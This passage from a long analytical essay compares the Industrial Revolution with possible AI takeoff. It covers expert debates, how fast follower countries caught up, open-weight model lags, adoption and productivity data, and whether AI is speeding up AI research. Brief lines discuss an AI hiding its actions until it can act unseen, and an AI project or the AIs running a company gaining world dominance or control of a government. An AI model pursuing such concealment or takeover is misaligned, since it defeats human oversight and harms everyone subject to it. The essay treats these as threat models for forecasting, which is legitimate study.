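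He bases his argument for an explosion on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence didn't require ever greater amounts of evolution. He admits that this is extremely oversimplified.

He also explains why the history of technology is a poor guide to AI. People have gained from agriculture, science and computers, but they could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much steeper. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as writing in 2008, "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come." On this argument, the Industrial Revolution is evidence about growth when minds stay the same.

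When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the four-year test in 2021, Yudkowsky applied the idea of a threshold to output. He said he expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend, and that governments and companies take so long to approve and adopt new technology that weaker AI would hardly affect output. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might also wait to act until it could hide everything.

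Christiano had asked for historical examples of the sudden progress that people who expect a fast takeoff have in mind. Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, and the AI systems AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, but not the Industrial Revolution. He accepted that each of his examples had precursors, but thought they did little to prepare the world. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slower versions of the aeroplane that succeeded.

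Christiano responded to the argument from evolution by saying that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should find such changes earlier, while the gains are still small. The comparison with evolution also depends on the timescale. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans, out of 500 million years of animal evolution, correspond to about one year of AI research since 1955. It calls this comparison very forced, but on that timescale even a gradual change in abilities would be too quick for the four-year test.

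They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI and human researchers to be contributing about equally at the point when AI overtook them. AI might then double the speed of research in six months and again in three, rather than suddenly doubling it every few seconds. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was ignoring how differently a process behaves just below and just above the point where it sustains itself. But Christiano did think a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing or able.

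Bostrom comes closer than Yudkowsky to using industrialization as a precedent, though his case doesn't rest on past growth either. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two breaks in his account of takeoff, both of which follow from assumptions about self-improvement. Progress speeds up when AI reaches human level, and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. Martin argues that self-improvement alone would make progress fast but wouldn't cause a jump unless it changed abruptly from impossible to possible. AI already helps researchers a little, so he expects that help to grow steadily.

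Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late for the warning to help. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but he didn't rule it out under his own. He asked what people could observe before the end of the world that would favour his own view, and neither of them found a clear answer.

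## How fast other countries followed Britain, and what that says about AI leads

Yudkowsky expects one AI to leave every competitor behind, while Hanson expects competitors to stay fairly close together. Britain's experience is relevant because it industrialized first and then lost its lead, though its rivals took decades to catch up. Rival AI developers or countries may be only months apart, but a lead of a few months could matter as much as Britain's lead of decades did if AI improves fast enough.

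### When other countries started and when they passed Britain

The economic historian W. W. Rostow gave the best-known starting dates for industrialization in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). He called the start a "take-off", meaning a few decades in which investment rose from about 5% to over 10% of national income and growth became normal.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Start, years after Britain |
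|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | – |
| France | 1830–1860 | 47 |
| Belgium | 1833–1860 | 50 |
| United States | 1843–1860 | 60 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 67 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 95 |

These dates are too precise. Later estimates of British growth don't support a take-off within two decades, and many historians date Belgium's earlier. The rough spacing is still useful, with the nearest followers about two generations behind Britain and Japan about a century behind.

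Britain lost its lead at different times on different measures. In Angus Maddison's estimates, the United States passed Britain in total output in the early 1870s and in income per head around the start of the twentieth century. Germany passed Britain in total output shortly before the First World War but caught up in income per head only in the decades after the Second World War. Japan caught up in income per head around 1980.

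Even in 1870, Britain wasn't very far ahead of its closest rivals. By Maddison's figures, its income per head was about 1.3 times the American level and 1.7 times the French and German levels, but about six times the Indian level.

One reason for the modest lead is that Britain took so long to benefit from its inventions. In *Twentieth Century Growth*, Crafts and O'Rourke (2013) say that steam power contributed most to British productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. By then several other countries were industrializing too. But Crafts and O'Rourke also describe the Industrial Revolution as a huge shock that hit countries unequally, and to which the world economy is still adjusting.

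### Later starters grew faster

The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott compared how long countries took to go from 10% to 20% of the 1985 American income level. Countries that reached 10% before 1950 typically took about 45 years, and those that reached it later took about 15.

Robert Lucas expressed this pattern as a simple formula in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000). The leading economy grows at 2% a year. A country that has begun to industrialize grows faster the further behind it is, at roughly

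2% + 2.5% × ln(leader's income / follower's income).

If a country starts 50 years late, the leader is 2.7 times as rich by then. The follower initially grows at 4.5% a year and doubles its income in about 17 years, compared with 35 for the leader. A country that starts 100 years late initially grows at 7% a year and doubles its income in about 11 years. Late starters can grow faster because they copy methods that the leader had to invent.

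The gap closes slowly. In Lucas's formula, a 2.7-fold gap is still about 1.6-fold after 28 years. The follower never overtakes the leader in the formula, although the United States did overtake Britain. The formula applies only once a country has started growing. Lucas gives every stagnant country a separate chance of starting each year, and India and China started well over a century after Britain.

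### Britain's attempt to keep its technology

Parliament tried to stop the copying. An act of 1718 made it illegal to recruit metalworkers, clockmakers and some other artisans for work abroad, and later acts extended the ban to textile workers. From 1774 Parliament also restricted the export of textile tools and machines, and in the 1780s it added tools for making iron and steel goods. It lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824, began to license some machinery exports soon after, and repealed the remaining restrictions on machinery in 1843.

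People evaded these laws from early on. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a water-powered cotton mill at Ratingen, near Düsseldorf, about 13 years after Arkwright opened his at Cromford, and named it Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of the machines, and had them running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

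Machines crossed borders within 10 to 20 years of their first use, despite Britain's export bans. Sustained growth in Germany and the United States began some 60 years after it did in Britain, because those countries needed mechanics, capital, transport and fuel as well as the machines. The bans may have slowed the copying a little, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them.

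A lag in AI could likewise mean either the time a follower needs to match a system or the much longer time it needs to get the same economic benefit from it.

### Hanson's argument that first movers gain less each time

Hanson argued in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, that the first to adopt a new growth mode have gained less with each transition. In his account, Britain didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else. He therefore expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality.

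Hanson suggests three possible causes. One is that information now spreads more easily, which he also stressed when he debated Yudkowsky later that year. Another is that economies depend on each other over larger areas, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its trading partners. The third is that fewer human generations now fit into one doubling of the economy, so first movers have less time to multiply before others catch up. He thinks this last cause is the least robust, and it seems particularly doubtful for AI, because copying an AI takes far less time than raising a child.

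The gains look moderate if we compare Britain with France, but not if we compare Western Europe with India, where the gap lasted for generations. Hanson's trend also rests on four transitions, two of which, the arrival of animal brains and of humans, were biological.

### When the same lead is worth more

The opposite argument measures a lead in doublings. If leader and follower go through the same steady growth at different times, the leader is ahead by a factor of

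2^(lead / doubling time).

| What is growing | Lead | Doubling time | Leader is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British income per head, 1700–1870 | 50 years | 145 years | 1.3 times |
| An economy growing 2% a year | 50 years | 35 years | 2.7 times |
| A capability doubling every 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| A capability doubling every month | 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |

A four-month lead in a capability that doubles every four months is a lead of one doubling, the same as a 35-year lead in an economy growing at 2% a year. But doubling the length of the tasks an AI can do, for example, doesn't necessarily double anyone's income or military strength.

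Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to allow complete world domination. He starts from Christiano's description of takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the introduction of iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes everything 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

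An economy growing at 2% a year is only about 1.8 times larger after 30 years, so this argument depends on weapons improving much faster than output. That is plausible for warships and aircraft, but Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and no great power ever had a 30-year lead over all the others. He also overstates the value of a six-month lead, which he puts at 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. By his own conversion it would be worth 5 to 50 years, and it would reach 30 only if AI progress were at least 60 times faster than industrial-era progress.

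He then explained how one project could get so far ahead even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster. In his model, every project can use all published ideas plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if it produces only a small share of the world's new ones. He did not expect leaks to speed up as much as the research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He argued that Britain's bans failed because an entire economy leaks far more than an AI project. He gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world in a takeoff of this kind.

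### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later concluded that this argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

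The table's last two rows give an example. Suppose that a developer is four months ahead and that the doubling time falls from four months to one:

- If each developer relies entirely on its own discoveries, the follower stays four months behind, and the gap grows from 2 times to 16 times.
- If all new progress comes from ideas that both can use, the leader keeps only its original advantage of one doubling. The gap stays at 2 times, and the lead shrinks to one month.

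Faster progress therefore makes a lead more valuable only if the leader produces much of that progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo now thinks keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But he still thinks a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

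Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if growth sped up. He was more doubtful that a company could do this. Kokotajlo replied that a company, or the AIs running it, might gain control of a government instead of fighting one.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how one country could pull ahead of the rest without war. If every country grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI that can do both mental and physical work could restore the feedback loop in which rising output speeds up growth, and larger countries would then grow faster than smaller ones.

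In its simplest version, output follows a hyperbolic curve, where B = 1 in the formula g = s × y^B. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another and neither trades. When the larger economy is halfway to the date at which its curve reaches infinity, it is 3 times as large as the other. At 90% of the way, it is 11 times as large.

Trade changes this, because a group of trading countries grows like a single economy. If the United States produced 25% of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach this level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

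A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight gives a share of about 73%, which may be how Forethought got its figure. The bigger problem is that the size of Britain's rise depends on the starting date. In Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose about threefold between 1700 and 1870, from about 3% to 9%, but roughly eightfold from 1500, when it was about 1%. Tripling the American ratio would give the United States a share of only about 50%, which would not clearly pass the threshold.

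A country with more than half of world output would still lose some income if it cut off trade to get ahead. No country can make advanced computer chips by itself, for example, because the supply chain is spread across several countries. Forethought thinks the loss might be worth accepting if it lasted only weeks or months, and that the leader could threaten to end trade to get better terms. Partners might also hesitate to join a bloc, because if 51 of 100 equally rich people can form one and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

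The strongest objection is that a leader has to discover new technologies, whereas a follower can buy them, steal them or take them apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Much of the machinery that AI would direct is also in other countries, so a company with advanced AI might earn the most by telling workers in a German factory how to build robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is a group of allies outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips.

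Britain tried this for more than a century and largely failed. But its main aim was to protect its manufacturers, it could not monitor trade nearly as well as a modern state can, and its artisans could carry the key knowledge in their heads.

### How far behind the followers are now

Recent estimates mostly compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these estimates.

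| Estimate published | What Epoch AI measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capabilities index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capabilities index | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The longer lags in the table come from narrower tests, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling behind overall. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on the general index widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

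If a capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind trails by a factor of 2, and one seven months behind trails by a factor of 3.4. These lags of 0.3 to 0.6 years are at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. By his conversion, they would match a 30-year industrial lead only if AI progress were 50 to 90 times faster than industrial progress.

The estimates are less precise than they look. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range overlaps with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest closed model released that week.

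A lag of this kind also measures how old a closed model the follower has matched, not how long the follower will take to match the best one. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60.

The leading companies are much closer to each other. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models that scored between 155.3 and 157.7 on Epoch AI's index. This gap is more like the one between Britain and its neighbours than the one between Britain and India. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so if a company kept its best system to itself, the index would understate its lead.

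### Copying, chips and secrecy

AI can spread much faster than textile machinery did. Slater had to rebuild Arkwright's machines from memory, while anyone with enough computers can run an exact copy of a published model. Competitors can also learn from closed models. Forethought notes that they can train on the outputs of a model that a company sells, and that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build, even though OpenAI hadn't published the model. Followers' models can also do valuable work before they match the leader's. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

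But much of this copying depends on companies choosing to publish or sell their models, and they could stop. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post pointed out that competitors could examine a new farming method or machine, but would find it extremely difficult to copy an AI that stayed on its owner's servers. Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in a takeoff and use everyone else's research while hiding their own. If that happened, today's lags would be a poor guide to lags during a takeoff.

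Chips are also harder to copy than spinning machines. German and American mechanics could build Arkwright's machines from local wood and metal, but recreating the production of advanced chips would mean repeating decades of work by specialized firms in several countries. Controls on chips might therefore last longer than Britain's bans. Even if a country obtained a model, the controls would limit how many copies it could run, which an index of model quality doesn't measure.

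Access to technology was not enough for much of the world to catch up in the nineteenth century. India had railways and mechanized cotton mills by the 1850s, yet its income per head hardly rose until the middle of the twentieth century. In a Forethought chart, China's income per head was still about a third of the American level in 2022, and India's about a seventh. Similarly, a country could download an AI model within months of its release but lack the chips, electricity or firms to make much use of it.

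## Measured AI progress and adoption beside the industrial record

Even the country that develops a technology may wait a long time to benefit from it. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet steam barely raised British productivity for the next two generations. Forecasters who expect AI to spread slowly cite delays like this one, while those who expect a takeoff cite how fast AI's abilities are growing and signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

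### Steam's small contribution before 1830

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. In his accounts, a machine raises productivity when firms install more of it per worker and when it gets cheaper to run. The gain from installing more is the machines' share of national income multiplied by the growth in machines per worker. From 1800 to 1830, steam engines' share of national income was 0.4% and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so installing more engines added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

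The gain from lower steam running costs is the money saved as a share of national output. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, Britain was saving about £38 million a year by 1910, or 1.8% of its output. Spread over the forty years, that gain is 0.05% a year.

| Period | Added by steam engines, % a year | Added by railways, % a year | Total |
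|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

British steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 160,000 in 1830, a rise of about 5% a year, while the whole economy grew at less than 2%. But steam engines still made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital in 1830, so their fast growth hardly changed the total. Until then, water supplied as much power as steam and was cheaper for many uses. High-pressure engines burned less than half as much coal for the same power, but textile mills could use them economically only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

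Crafts puts the delay between Watt's steam engine and its main effect at about 80 years, though the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on American growth. Information technology was faster still, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That is almost twice steam's best figure, though differences in how statisticians measure computer prices account for up to 0.2 points of it. Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect AI to take as long as steam did.

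Steam is also a poor stand-in for the whole Industrial Revolution. Crafts estimates that British productivity grew by about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and that steam accounted for less than a tenth of that growth. He calls explaining nineteenth-century growth mainly by steam misconceived. So the 80-year delay is evidence about how one technology spread, while the growth that forecasters extrapolate came from many technologies at once.

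### The argument for slow spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his 2025 essay of the same name with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. They think AI will be about as important as earlier general-purpose technologies and could eventually automate most mental tasks, as machines have taken over most physical work. But they expect the pace to depend much more on how quickly firms can adopt AI than on what it can do in a test.

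A firm has to trust an AI system, connect it to its other software and change how its staff work before handing over a task. Even a system that books the right flight 95 times out of 100 needs someone to check every booking. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They say many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

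*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, applies the industrial record to AI. It relies on Crafts for the claim that steam's gains came only after 1830, so it is not independent evidence for that claim. Kishtainy adds that gains took time because each technology required work to be reorganized. Steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed the layout of production lines, and computers changed how offices worked. He calls AI's contribution to productivity modest so far but expects it to arrive faster than earlier technologies' did. He doubts that growth will explode, because much of the economy is physical and AI would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and poaching eggs.

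*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to this reasoning because AI's impacts might be gradual only at first, so their gradual arrival doesn't show that AI is like past technologies. The objection is logically sound. Steam's contribution in 1820 was tiny, and a forecast based on it would have missed the railways. But a small early effect isn't evidence of a large later one either, since many minor inventions also began with small effects.

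### Business use and productivity in 2026

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. At that rate, the share doubles in under two years. British steam power took about 11 years to double between 1830 and 1870. The two measures differ, though. The survey counts a business as using AI if one employee asks a chatbot a question, while the steam figure measures horsepower, which had to be bought, housed and fuelled.

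In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averages the Bureau's last six surveys and reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. He also explains that longer comparisons mislead because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Most of that jump probably comes from the new wording. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the survey began to ask about "Super Intelligence", so future figures may not be comparable with these.

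Using AI is also different from depending on it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. These owners volunteered for a business course, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about small firms in general, and the gap between the two figures is more informative.

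AI's effect on productivity is hard to find. American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on the same release, reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The difference of 0.7 points is almost twice what steam added at its peak. But the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the latest year is no better than the average since 2019. The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth at a yearly rate, and single quarters vary a lot.

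Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kishtainy explains that this share falls when machines displace workers faster than new tasks appear, but other things can lower it too, so the figure alone doesn't show that AI caused the drop.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). But on average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5% a year, slightly more than steam and railways added in their best two decades. If the executives are right, AI will have reached steam's peak contribution within about seven years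 of ChatGPT's release, and economic growth will still look ordinary.

### Capability and revenue

Epoch AI combines many tests of what AI can do into a single capabilities index. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, and the pace has been fairly steady since. A single increase in the rate followed by steady growth looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than a curve that keeps accelerating, but two and a half years is a short period to judge by.

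Growth in the inputs alone would produce about the same steady growth in the index. The index rises with the logarithm of the computation used to train a model, and in Epoch AI's data a tenfold increase in computation goes with about 15 more points. Each year, the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold, and better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers get from the same amount. Together these make 12- to 15-fold growth a year, enough to add 16 to 18 points. So the recorded pace doesn't require AI to be speeding up its own development.

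The AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues report from Epoch AI's data, and Anthropic's has grown faster. A tripling is also the dividing line in Christiano's simple model between takeoffs that pass the four-year test and those that don't. But revenue is an unreliable guide to AI output. It leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, which Cunningham and colleagues think is much larger than the revenue. The companies also fund most of their research with investors' money, so their spending depends more on what investors expect than on current sales.

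Both the index and the revenue resemble steam's early record in that something small is growing far faster than the economy around it, and contributes little to the total until it becomes large. AI is growing faster than steam did, since a quantity that triples every year doubles in under eight months. If AI revenue were 0.1% of an economy and kept tripling, it would be 2.7% three years later and about 24% two years after that. The two sides disagree about whether it can keep tripling.

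### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence that AI helps to develop AI comes mostly from the companies that sell it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files.

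Other figures of this kind, several of them collected by Cunningham and colleagues, are also self-reported:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure activity, and more code need not mean more progress.
- In April 2026 an Anthropic model made better research decisions than the company's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models it released in 2025.
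- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
- OpenAI's median researcher used almost no AI in dollar terms in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August, on a company chart that Willison reproduced.

Outside evidence is thinner and less favourable. A 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. They had stronger models than the programmers in the trial, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

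Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. This finding is self-reported too, but a company that wanted to advertise its models' research ability would have had little reason to understate their effect on that pace.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI's help with research could become self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computation for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, so developers get more from each unit of computation. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models contribute to research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

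(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, here the percentage change in an output when its input rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is below 1, each pass around the loop produces a smaller gain than the one before, and the gains die out, as the neutrons did in Fermi's pile before the last step.

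They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last factor, based on the relation between training computation and Epoch AI's index, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Nobody has measured the middle factor properly, but they calculate that it would need to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would then have to make research about 15% more productive.

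Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025, when the gain from AI was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

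The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to the 10 times a year that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives for all the methods used to build a model. At 10 times a year, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But with the recent surge in computation spent on coding models, research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return and raises the threshold again.

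Another method in the same paper gives a much weaker feedback loop. If one more index point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of an AI researcher, its effect on total research depends on the share of the research budget spent running those copies. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on them, or all of it at the low end of the range. The companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect it is still lower than the shares spent on staff and on experiments. They also consider the 16% to 35% estimate out of date.

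A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, and in this model steady progress would eventually run at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the pace that outside inputs alone would give. Anthropic looked for a speedup of roughly this size and didn't find it. Either the real gain per point is smaller than 9%, as Anthropic suspects, or the effect hasn't had time to build up.

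Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach the wider economy. AI could improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check each attempt, but much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might also be brief, because if some part of the process is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency.

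In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists warn against relying on its numbers. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the "reproduction number" used for epidemics to improvements in AI. It argues that improvements can start to compound before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast without compounding. Neither the speed of the index nor the share of research that Claude leads can therefore show whether improvements are compounding.

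### Why current figures don't settle the dispute

Both sides predicted rising capability and slow adoption, so these trends don't count against either. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a third member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. It grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both camps tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, lists what all five writers expect before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply.

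Both camps thought that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, and they expected automating part of AI research to speed up the whole only modestly because the remaining parts would hold it back. When the essay appeared, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035. High test scores, 25% of businesses using AI and flat productivity growth in 2026 are consistent with any of those dates, and with strong AGI never arriving. Models in which some tasks hold back all the others also predict a period in which productivity growth changes little.

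The two camps disagree about what happens once AI can automate the last parts of AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, the AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement to start within 2 to 10 years and make present limits on AI irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as the need for data from real use, to slow progress even then. They think strong AGI won't come out of a laboratory, because a system has to learn from working in the world.

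The test between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the *AI 2027* camp's is how fast AI improves once it does nearly all of the research, with staff and computation growing no faster than before. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if capability then improved several times as fast for a year or more and businesses began to hand over whole jobs instead of single tasks. They accept that achieving self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. If AI did nearly all of the research for several years and progress stayed close to its old trend, the *AI 2027* camp would be wrong. A surge in capability that left output and employment unchanged would be harder to interpret, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag and their critics could say that the effects were still to come.

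Outsiders can't yet see most of what they would need to judge how much AI speeds up research inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish without giving away much, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computation, and with both. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so by their threshold Anthropic would be close to a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

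## Where the causes of the two cases differ

The Industrial Revolution had no close counterpart to the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure, in which AI helps develop better AI. A steam engine could pump water out of the mine that supplied its coal, but it couldn't design a better engine. AI also differs from industrial machinery in the input it would have to replace, in how quickly its workforce could grow, and in whether it might pursue aims of its own. Some of these differences make a fast or sudden takeoff more likely than the industrial record suggests, and others less likely.

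### Replacing land and replacing labour

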